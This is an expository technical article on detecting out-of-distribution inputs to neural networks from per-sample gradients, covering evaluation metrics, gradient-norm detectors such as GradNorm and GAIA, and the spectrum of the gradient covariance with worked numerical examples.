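# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the spectrum of a network's per-sample gradients

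## What out-of-distribution detection asks and what a per-sample gradient is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that do not resemble its training data. Inputs that do resemble it are called in-distribution (ID). The task is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained on ten kinds of object divides a total probability of one among those ten kinds for any image, even an X-ray or a page of text, and it often gives one of them a high probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

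Most detectors use values that the network computes while making its prediction. A smaller group uses gradients. For each input, these methods calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the network's output, and they compare the resulting vector with those from ID inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and kinds of unfamiliarity

A detector reduces each input to a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. If high scores mean familiar inputs, the detector accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest, which might then go to a person. Some work, such as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), uses the opposite convention, in which a high score means OOD. The threshold normally comes from ID data alone, because nobody has a representative sample of everything the model might meet. The usual choice, described in *Low-Dimensional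 Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is to set it so that a large share of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. Detectors that work on a finished network without retraining it are called post-hoc detectors.

Researchers disagree more than the formalism suggests about what should count as unfamiliar. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define OOD by the label. A car is OOD for a classifier of animals, but a blurred dog is still ID because "dog" is still the right answer. Valdenegro-Toro defines ID more narrowly and counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD.

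OOD inputs are defined only by not being ID, and Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradPCA* that no detector is best against every possible source of them. They aim at a narrower target, the region of input space where ID data occur at all. Benchmarks can only use particular datasets as examples of OOD inputs, so a published detection rate may not hold for other datasets.

Benchmarks usually sort the datasets that stand in for OOD inputs by difficulty, into near OOD sets, which resemble the training data, and far OOD sets, which differ from it greatly. Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 as a near OOD set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The CIFAR-100 images show other objects but come from the same parent collection. Their far OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes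 cover too much for sorting by content to work, so for ImageNet they sorted the OOD datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. The near group there is therefore harder partly because it was chosen that way.

### Measuring a detector

The false positive rate at 95% acceptance, FPR95, is the percentage of OOD images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. If 30 of 100 OOD images pass, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and a score with no information would give 95%.

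The second common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the share of pairs of one ID image and one OOD image in which the ID image has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Pairing every ID image with every OOD image here gives 10,000 pairs, so if the ID image scores higher in 9,000 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 90%. Chance is 50%, and higher is better. The curve itself plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold changes.

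A detector can be better on one measure and worse on the other, because FPR95 depends on a single point of the ROC curve and AUROC depends on the whole curve. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared their score with an older one on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using house numbers as the OOD set. Their score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

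FPR95 also depends on which class a paper treats as positive, and this varies between papers. Liu and colleagues treat ID as positive, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their figure is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), treated ID as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

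Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but a detector's usefulness in practice does. If the detector in the example receives 1,000 inputs, of which only 10 are OOD, it rejects about 50 ID inputs and 7 OOD inputs. About seven in eight rejections are then false alarms, even though the detector's FPR95 would be respectable in a published paper.

### Features, logits and the detectors built on them

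A classifier turns an image into a vector of activations, layer by layer. The vector that enters the final layer is the feature, $h$. The final layer multiplies it by a weight matrix and adds a bias, $z = Wh + b$, and so produces one number per class, the logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

All of this happens in the forward pass, the ordinary computation of a prediction. A detector that uses only such quantities is activation-based. Four of them serve as standard points of comparison:

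- Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, takes the largest $p_c$ as the score.
- The energy score of Liu and colleagues is $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the negative of a quantity they call the energy; it tends to be larger for ID inputs.
- The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far $h$ lies from the nearest class average, with distances scaled by how widely the features spread in each direction.
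- The nearest-neighbour score of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescales $h$ to length one and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training feature.

The first two scores look almost alike, but softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and raises the energy score by 5. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number received maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any threshold to separate usefully, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

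None of the four methods is best on all test data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, nearest neighbours had the highest AUROC of the four on near OOD data for CIFAR-10, at 90.6%. On ImageNet, it scored 90.2% on far OOD data but only 71.1% on near OOD data, where the simple maximum probability scored 76.0%.

### The gradient of one input

To obtain a gradient one first needs a single number to differentiate. Call it $s(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ the list of all the network's parameters; it might be a logit, a loss or the energy. The per-sample gradient is

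$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta\, s(x;\theta),$$

a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which $s$ changes when that parameter alone changes a little. A network with ten million parameters thus yields a vector of ten million entries for every image. Training uses the same kind of derivative, but it averages over a batch of examples and then moves the parameters. A detector keeps the gradient of each input separate and leaves the parameters where they are.

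From here on, "gradient" without qualification means the derivative with respect to the parameters. Some detectors also use the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel and describes how $s$ would change if the image changed, with the parameters held constant. Lee and colleagues shift every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the Mahalanobis score, then compute the score. With house numbers as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 network, this step alone raised AUROC from 93.9% to 98.3%.

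Within a linear layer the gradient has a simple form. Let the layer receive the activation vector $a$ and compute $u = Wa + b$. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for these derivatives, works from the output back towards the input and delivers to the layer an error signal $\delta$, whose entries $\delta_i = \partial s/\partial u_i$ measure how strongly $s$ depends on each of the layer's outputs. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $u_i$, and it does so by multiplying $a_j$. The chain rule then gives

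$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i a_j, \qquad\text{or, for the whole matrix,}\qquad \nabla_W s = \delta a^{\top}.$$

The outer product of a column and a row is the matrix of every pairwise product of their entries. Alasmary (2026) derives the same result entry by entry in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*.

A small case makes it concrete. Let the activation entering the layer be $a = (2, 1)$ and suppose the rest of the network computes $s = 3u_1 - u_2$, so that $\delta = (3, -1)$. Then

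$$\nabla_W s = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can check the top left entry by raising $W_{11}$ by 0.01. This raises the first output $u_1$ by 0.02 and $s$ by 0.06, which is 6 times 0.01. The second row is the first multiplied by $-1/3$, and a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank one. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2,000 numbers therefore determine all one million gradient entries.

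Because of this form, the inner product of two inputs' gradients for one layer's weights is $(\delta\cdot\delta')(a\cdot a')$, the similarity of the error signals times the similarity of the activations. A second input with $a' = (1, -2)$ has $a\cdot a' = 0$, so its gradient is perpendicular to the one above whatever its error signal is. At the final layer, $a$ is the feature $h$, so a gradient detector there partly measures what activation-based detectors use.

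Bakker, Henry and Hodas (2018), in *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives*, show that the result holds for the derivative of any smooth function of the network's outputs, but only for one sample at a time. An average over many inputs generally has higher rank. The result also fails for convolutional layers, the usual building block of image networks, because each convolutional weight acts at many positions in the image and its derivative sums the contributions from all of them.

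### Directions of spread, in two dimensions

Comparing a gradient with those of the training data calls for a summary of where the latter point. Imagine a network with only two parameters and four ID inputs, with gradients $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their mean is zero. The covariance matrix subtracts the mean $\bar g$ from each gradient and averages the products of the entries:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (g_n-\bar g)(g_n-\bar g)^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

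An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying $C$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(9,9)$, so that direction has eigenvalue 9. Multiplying $C$ by $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$, so that direction has eigenvalue 1. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the gradients along its direction, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Here the direction $(1,1)$ accounts for nine tenths of the total variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keeps the first $k$, which span the principal subspace.

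Subtracting the mean can change the answer completely. Add $(3,-3)$ to all four gradients. The centred covariance stays as it was, but the uncentred matrix, which averages the products of the raw entries, becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 14 & -5 \\ -5 & 14 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 19 along $(1,-1)$ and 9 along $(1,1)$. The leading direction is now the one that came last before, because the uncentred matrix mixes the average gradient with the variation around it.

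Orthogonal projection splits a new gradient $g$ into a part inside the principal subspace and a part perpendicular to it. If the columns of $U$ are the retained eigenvectors, scaled to length one, the inside part is $UU^{\top}g$. For the original four gradients, suppose the only retained direction is the diagonal $(1,1)$. A new gradient $(5,3)$ then splits into $(4,4)$ inside and $(1,-1)$ outside, and the inside part has 97% of the length of the whole gradient. For $(3,-5)$, the inside part is $(-1,-1)$, which has 24% of the length. Both gradients have length $\sqrt{34}$, so a detector that used only length could not separate them. Seleznova and colleagues subtract a mean gradient, then use the ratio of the inside part's length to the whole length as their score. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection. Classical PCA detectors use the length of the outside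 part instead.

Real gradients have millions of coordinates, and a few directions need not capture most of a gradient. Wu and colleagues measured how much they capture for a ten-class image classifier, after centring the gradients and rescaling each coordinate. With 10 principal directions, the part of a training gradient left outside had about 60% of the gradient's length, so by Pythagoras the part inside had about 80%. With 200 directions, the outside part fell to 8%. Images not used in training gave nearly the same figures, 62% and 8%. "A few" therefore means a couple of hundred here, which is still tiny compared with the number of parameters. The usual explanation is that training makes the gradients of same-class inputs similar.

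These measurements cover only familiar inputs. For the spectrum to detect OOD inputs, the gradients of unfamiliar inputs must also lie in noticeably different directions. An OOD input whose gradient falls inside the principal subspace will go undetected. The hypothesis behind spectral gradient detectors is that this seldom happens, because familiar inputs require parameter changes in a few shared directions and unfamiliar inputs require changes in others.

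## Choosing what to differentiate when the test input has no label

Training differentiates the loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. A test input has no label to supply $y$. Computing a separate gradient for every possible class would remove the need for one, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, as Lee and AlRegib (2020) note in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, and an ImageNet classifier has a thousand. Most detectors therefore differentiate one number that does not depend on the true label.

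### Quantities computed from the logits

If the chosen number $s$ depends on the parameters only through the logits, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta s = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_c}\, \nabla_\theta z_c .$$

Every such choice gives a weighted sum of the same $C$ logit gradients, and only the weights $\partial s/\partial z_c$ differ. The table lists the weights for five choices. The last two columns give the sum of the absolute weights for a confident three-class prediction, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and an uncertain one, (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

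| Quantity differentiated | Weight on the gradient of logit $c$ | Total, confident | Total, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from a uniform prediction | $p_c - 1/C$ | 1.29 | 0.13 |
| Loss on the predicted label $\hat y$ | $p_c - 1$ if $c=\hat y$, otherwise $p_c$ | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| Energy score | $p_c$ | 1 | 1 |
| Largest logit | 1 if $c=\hat y$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the logits | 1 | 3 | 3 |

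The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution measures how far a prediction is from giving every class the same probability. The loss on the predicted label uses the network's top class in place of the true label, so it is higher when the network gives that class a lower probability.

The energy score's gradient is an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Wu and colleagues use this gradient, with the sign reversed, because the energy score requires no label and is computed from the same logits as the class probabilities. The GradPCA detector of Seleznova and colleagues differentiates the largest logit by default. For a confident prediction, the two gradients are nearly the same because almost all the weight is on one class. They differ when the two largest logits are close. The energy gradient then combines the gradients of both logits,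 while the gradient of the largest logit switches abruptly from one to the other when their order changes.

Summing the logits ignores the prediction altogether. At the final layer, the resulting gradient is just the feature $h$ repeated once per class. The sum also connects two of the other choices, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \log\sum_c e^{z_c} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c z_c - \log C,$$

where $u$ is the uniform distribution. The gradient of the divergence is therefore the energy score's gradient minus the average logit gradient.

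Using the whole predicted distribution as the target fails because the weights become $p_c - p_c$, which are all zero, so the gradient vanishes. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports an average AUROC of 72.5% for the norm of this gradient, which must come from rounding error or from code that departs from the formula. The paper's own method, ExGrad, computes the gradient for each label separately, takes its norm, and then averages these norms, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It averaged 92.6% over six pairings of three small image datasets.

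### Targets taken from the input itself

A self-supervised task needs no class labels because its target comes from the input itself. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image and reconstructs it, so the image is its own target. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, differentiated the reconstruction error with respect to the weights of the decoder, the half that rebuilds the image. They argued that an anomaly would require larger changes to those weights than a normal image.

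The detector GradCon uses the direction of a gradient rather than its size. During training, an extra loss term favors gradients that point the same way as the average of the earlier ones. At test time, the score combines the reconstruction error with the cosine similarity between the new gradient and that average. In tests where one CIFAR-10 class was normal and the other nine were anomalies, the gradient term alone had an average AUROC of 66.1%, against 56.4% for the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. The combined score reached 66.4%, barely above the 65.7% of the best competing method. GradCon also requires its own training, so it can't be added to a finished classifier.

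De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, apply the idea to models that predict where vehicles will go. The natural loss compares the predicted path with the real one, which isn't yet known when the detector runs. So they split the observed path in two and train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the first. They leave the original model's encoder unchanged. The score is the L2 norm of the gradient of this forecasting loss with respect to the activations entering the decoder's last layer.

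On Shifts, a driving dataset whose test scenes include cities and weather absent from training, the score had an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. This result depended on both the task and which parameters the gradient covered. The forecasting loss itself scored 51.0%, close to chance, and its gradient with respect to all parameters scored 58.7%. The last-layer gradient of an autoencoder that reconstructed the whole observed path scored 50.6%. In a driving simulator, the forecasting score separated collisions from safe episodes with an AUROC of 96.1% one second before impact at an intersection.

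### GradNorm and its predecessor

Lee and AlRegib keep the classifier but pair each test input with a label never used in training, which they call a confounding label. This label marks every class as correct. They compute the binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and record the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights or biases. They then train a small second network to distinguish ID from OOD inputs using these norms.

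The reasoning is that a familiar image only requires the network to connect known features to a strange label, while an unfamiliar one also requires new features. A network trained on handwritten digits did give smaller gradients for digits than for photographs, although the loss values overlapped. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the detector's AUROC was 99.8%. But the second network had trained on examples from the OOD dataset used in the test, an advantage a deployed detector would not have.

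Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, removed the second network and used the norm itself as the score. Their method, GradNorm, became the usual reference point for later gradient detectors. It differentiates the divergence from a uniform prediction with respect to the final layer's weight matrix $W$, then adds up the absolute values of all the entries, which is the L1 norm:

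$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial W} \right\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c - \log C .$$

A high score means the input is in-distribution. Since $\log C$ is constant, the gradient is the average of the cross-entropy gradients for all $C$ possible labels, and one backward pass computes it. The method has no settings to tune and needs no out-of-distribution data.

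Huang and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet classifier with four OOD datasets: plants from iNaturalist, two scene datasets, and textures. Average FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for the energy score, 77.0% for maximum softmax probability and 81.7% for the Mahalanobis score. AUROC rose less, from 82.7% for energy to 86.3%. On a second architecture, DenseNet-121, FPR95 fell from 51.3% to 41.0% while AUROC improved by under one point, so most of the gain there was near the 95% threshold. Later re-runs on smaller datasets were much less favourable.

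They also varied the parts of the recipe:

- **Layer.** Gradients from the first of the network's four blocks gave an FPR95 of 73.5%, those from the fourth 65.1%, and those from all parameters together 69.4%. The final layer alone gave 54.7%, and it is also the cheapest to compute.
- **Norm.** L1 did best on all four OOD datasets, ahead of L2 by as much as 22 points of FPR95. The largest single entry did worst. Huang and colleagues suggest that higher-order norms give too much influence to a few large entries.
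- **Model size.** Among five related networks, FPR95 was 55.8% for a 101-layer model and 66.2% for one with the same depth and three times the width.

For a fair comparison with GradNorm, the second network in Lee and AlRegib's detector was trained on random noise instead of real OOD images. GradNorm's FPR95 was then 15 points lower than that detector's.

### Gradients with respect to activations

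Before De Vita and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already differentiated with respect to activations instead of parameters in *GAIA*. They took these derivatives, called attribution gradients, from methods for explaining image classifications, where they indicate which parts of an image contributed to a class. A linear layer's parameter gradient is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$ of the error signal $\delta$ and the activations $a$ that entered the layer. The derivative with respect to the layer's output is $\delta$ alone, so an attribution gradient taken there leaves out $a$. Attribution gradients are also more practical to compute for a batch, because each image has its own activations, whereas all the images share the parameters. One backward pass therefore gives a separate attribution gradient for each image.

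GAIA has two versions. GAIA-Z differentiates the predicted class's logit and counts the share of nonzero derivatives in each channel. OOD images tend to have more nonzero derivatives, as if the prediction depended on almost everything. GAIA-A differentiates $\sum_c \log p_c$, which is GradNorm's divergence multiplied by $-C$, plus a constant. It averages the derivatives within each channel and divides the size of that average by the square root of a similar average at the last feature map. Both versions combine the channel values into a single norm, and a high value means OOD.

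On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet34 network, GAIA-Z had an average FPR95 of 3.3%, against 26.4% for the best competitor. Its average on ImageNet was much worse, at 52.9%, although it did well on textures, at 11.3%. GAIA-A reached 37.4% on ImageNet, better than GradNorm but behind the 32.2% of ASH, a method that prunes activations. Chen and colleagues report poorer results on vision transformers, for which attribution methods are less developed.

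### Why the sign of the gap changes

Lee and AlRegib expect larger gradients on OOD data, while Huang and colleagues expect larger gradients on ID data. The two groups use different losses, and the weights in the table explain most of the disagreement.

A cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches its target. In-distribution (ID) predictions tend to be confident, so they lie close to the network's top class and far from a uniform target. With the predicted label as the target, the absolute differences between predicted and target probabilities sum to $2(1-p_{\hat y})$, which approaches zero as confidence rises. With a uniform target, the sum is zero when the prediction is uniform and rises to $2(1-1/C)$ when it is certain. For either target, the L1 norm of the final-layer weight gradient equals this sum multiplied by the L1 norm of the feature vector.

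Huang and colleagues tested this by changing only the target. ID images had larger gradient norms than OOD images with the uniform target, but smaller norms with the predicted label, where the two distributions also overlapped heavily. Even after the score was reversed to account for this, FPR95 on one set of scenes was 48 points higher with the predicted label than with the uniform target.

The other objectives do not fix a sign as clearly. The energy weights always sum to one, so confidence alone does not change their total, and any gap must come from the logit gradients. Lee and AlRegib's all-ones label gives the weights $-(1-\sigma(z_c))/C$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts each logit separately into a probability. These weights depend on the absolute level of the logits, which softmax discards. Igoe and colleagues describe this loss as cross-entropy with a uniform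 target, which makes the conflict with GradNorm seem greater than it is. They also dispute Lee and AlRegib's explanation that unfamiliar inputs mainly require new features. If that were true, gradients from the whole network should detect these inputs better than gradients from the final layer, but in Igoe and colleagues' tests the deeper gradients helped little or made detection worse.

Even with a fixed objective, OOD inputs can have larger gradient norms than ID inputs on one network and smaller norms on another. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) ran GradNorm on two networks trained on house numbers. On a ResNet, its AUROC was between 97% and 98% for six OOD datasets. On a DenseNet, it was between 38% and 42%, so OOD images had the larger norms more often than not. GradNorm treats smaller norms as a sign of OOD inputs.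 This rule depends on OOD predictions being less confident or OOD features being smaller, and neither follows from the definition of the loss. With their own all-ones loss, the gap between ID and OOD norms narrowed as the training data became more varied, from digits to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

The trajectory study contains a similar reversal. On Shifts, OOD scenes had larger gradient norms, as De Vita and colleagues expected. On Argoverse, another driving dataset, they created OOD data by removing left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training set, and the removed manoeuvres often had smaller norms than the familiar ones. They suspect that removing so many examples kept training from converging, so the loss stayed high even on ID data.

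That explanation is plausible, because training makes individual ID gradients small only if the model fits each example closely. A minimum of the training loss requires only the average gradient to be zero. A close fit is harder to achieve for traffic than for labelled photographs, because the same past can lead to several futures. However, the reported AUROCs on Argoverse, from 70% to 79%, are hard to reconcile with a reversed gap if a larger norm always counts as OOD, because the AUROC would then be below 50%.

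Two papers misstate GradNorm's result, which is that gradient norms are lower on OOD inputs. De Vita and colleagues cite it as evidence that shifted inputs produce larger gradients. Wu and colleagues say GradNorm is based on the observation that ID gradients are smaller, but report the result correctly a few pages later. Anyone using a norm as a detector has to state the objective and check whether OOD inputs give larger or smaller norms on the network in question, which requires at least some OOD examples.

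### What a norm leaves out

A norm discards direction, so it cannot distinguish gradients of equal length, such as $(5,3)$ and $(3,-5)$ in the earlier example. This is Wu and colleagues' main criticism of earlier gradient detectors.

Using only the gradient's direction also removes some of the dependence on confidence. In a two-class network, the gradient of the loss on the predicted label weights the two logit gradients by $(1-p_{\hat y})\,(-1, 1)$ when the first class leads. Confidence changes only the factor $1-p_{\hat y}$, which scales the combination of logit gradients without changing its direction, so a score based on the angle of the raw gradient does not depend on that factor. The score can depend on it again if the detector first subtracts a mean gradient, because two gradients with the same direction but different lengths can then point in different directions.

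GradNorm uses ID data only to set its threshold, but a score based on gradient direction also needs a record of where ID gradients point. GradCon records only their average direction, which is not enough if ID gradients spread along several directions, as they do when each class has its own.

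## Computing the spectrum of the gradient covariance

The eigenvectors and spectrum of the gradient covariance describe more fully where in-distribution gradients point. One can find them by hand for a network with two parameters, but a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11.17 million. Its gradient covariance has about 125 trillion entries, which would take up about 500 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. Practical methods therefore find the leading eigenvectors without storing the full matrix.

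### Two matrices with the same eigenvalues

For a network with $P$ parameters, the gradients of $N$ ID samples form the columns of a $P$-by-$N$ matrix $F$. The uncentred gradient covariance is the $P$-by-$P$ matrix $FF^{\top}/N$. The product $F^{\top}F$ is only $N$-by-$N$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product $g_i\cdot g_j$ of the gradients of samples $i$ and $j$. This smaller matrix is the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK), called empirical because it comes from a real network rather than the infinitely wide one of the original theory.

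The two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose $v$ has length one and $F^{\top}Fv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda > 0$. Multiplying both sides by $F$ gives

$$FF^{\top}(Fv) = \lambda\,(Fv),$$

so $Fv$ is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is $v^{\top}F^{\top}Fv = \lambda$, and $u = Fv/\sqrt{\lambda}$ is therefore an eigenvector of length one.

Take two samples with gradient $(3,0)$ and two with gradient $(0,2)$. Then

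$$FF^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F^{\top}F = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 9 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has eigenvalues 18 and 8, and the second has 18, 8, 0 and 0. The second matrix's leading eigenvector is $v = (1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$, and $Fv/\sqrt{18}$ equals $(1,0)$, the leading direction in parameter space. Dividing by $N=4$ changes the nonzero eigenvalues to 4.5 and 2 but doesn't change the directions.

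Subtracting the mean $(1.5, 1)$ from every column of $F$ leaves $(1.5,-1)$ twice and $(-1.5,1)$ twice. All four columns lie on one line, so the centred covariance has only one nonzero eigenvalue, 13. In general, $C$ groups of identical gradients span at most $C$ directions, and at most $C-1$ after centring.

### Why a few eigenvalues dominate

The example is simple because the gradients within each pair are identical. Trained classifiers tend to approach that arrangement, with one group per class, and this tendency is called NTK alignment. An entry of the kernel measures how much learning on one sample affects another, because a small step $\eta$ along $g_j$ changes the output on sample $i$ by about $\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j$. As training proceeds, a step that raises the output for one photo of a dog starts to raise it for other dogs too, and hardly affects the output for cats. If the samples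 are sorted by class, the kernel then has large entries in square blocks along its diagonal and small entries elsewhere.

For $C$ classes with $m$ samples each, Seleznova and colleagues write this as

$$F^{\top}F = (G^{\top}G)\otimes \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} + \xi .$$

The columns of $G$ are the $C$ class-mean gradients. Here $\otimes$ replaces each entry of $G^{\top}G$ with an $m$-by-$m$ block of copies of that entry, and $\xi$ is the remainder. The first term has rank at most $C$, and its nonzero eigenvalues are $m$ times those of $G^{\top}G$. In the example, the class means are $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so $G^{\top}G$ has eigenvalues 9 and 4. Multiplying them by $m = 2$ gives 18 and 8 again, with $\xi = 0$.

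In a real network $\xi$ is not zero, and it tilts the estimated subspace. Seleznova and colleagues bound the tilt with the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how eigenvectors move when a matrix changes. If the true covariance has rank $C$ and the estimate differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in spectral norm, the projections onto the two leading subspaces differ by at most $2\epsilon/(\lambda_C-\epsilon)$ in the same norm, where $\lambda_C$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true covariance. Two projections can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches $\lambda_C/3$. Because the bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue, one class with a weak direction of its own can make it uninformative for the whole subspace.

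The choice of what to differentiate can also produce some of the block pattern. At the final layer, the gradient of the largest logit has the feature $h$ in the row for the predicted class and zeros in every other row. Two inputs with different predictions therefore have perpendicular gradients, even in an untrained network, so only the similarity inside each block is evidence of alignment. If one differentiates the sum of the logits instead, the inner product is $C\,h\cdot h'$, and every entry depends on the features.

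### The Hessian, the Fisher information and what they have in common with gradients

The idea that training singles out about as many directions as there are classes predates these detectors and comes from work on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along each eigenvector. Earlier studies had found that a classifier with $k$ classes has about $k$ large Hessian eigenvalues and many small ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, asked where the gradient of the training loss lies relative to the corresponding eigenvectors.

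"Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace" measures how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the span of the top ten Hessian eigenvectors for three networks, one trained on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10. This share started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. After about 100 training steps, the top-ten subspace changed little, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

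An exactly solvable model shows how this can happen. It is a two-class linear classifier whose only inputs are two perpendicular vectors with $d$ entries, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The model has $2d$ weights, but the loss depends on them only through two numbers: the difference between the logits at $\mu_1$ and the same difference at $\mu_2$. The loss is flat in the other $2d-2$ directions, so the Hessian has rank 2 and the gradient lies in the same two-dimensional subspace. The same pattern appeared in simulations that added a little variation around $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.

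Wu and colleagues cite this result to support compressing per-sample gradients, but it concerns the gradient averaged over the whole training set. Individual gradients can have large components that cancel in the average. For example, the gradients $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ average to $(1,0)$, which lies on the first axis although neither gradient is close to it. Concentration can also occur without meaningful classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and its product with the Hessian, which is large when the gradient lies in the top subspace, and found that it was still 0.86 for networks trained on random labels.

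Later studies provided evidence about individual gradients. Wu and colleagues cite Vardan Papyan's 2020 work on deep learning spectra for the finding that gradients from the same class point in similar directions. Seleznova and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Stanislav Fort and others for the observation that NTK alignment appears early in training.

Whether results about the Hessian carry over to the gradients in a detector depends on what the detector differentiates. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the $C$ logit gradients for one input, and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. Three matrices, each averaged over the data, are then easy to compare:

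$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{uncentred covariance of energy gradients:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}pp^{\top}J\big] \\
\text{Fisher information:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top})J\big] \\
\text{Hessian of the cross-entropy:}\quad & \text{Fisher information} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\nabla^2_\theta z_c\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The Fisher information measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to changes in the parameters. It is the covariance of the gradients of $\log p_c$, with the class $c$ drawn at random from the network's own predictions. Centring does not change it, because those gradients average to zero for every input. Using the correct labels instead of random draws gives the empirical Fisher, which agrees with the Fisher information only if the labels follow the predicted probabilities.

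The Hessian equals the Fisher information when its extra term is zero. This happens when the predictions match the labels exactly or when the logits are linear in the parameters, as they are in the final layer's weights.

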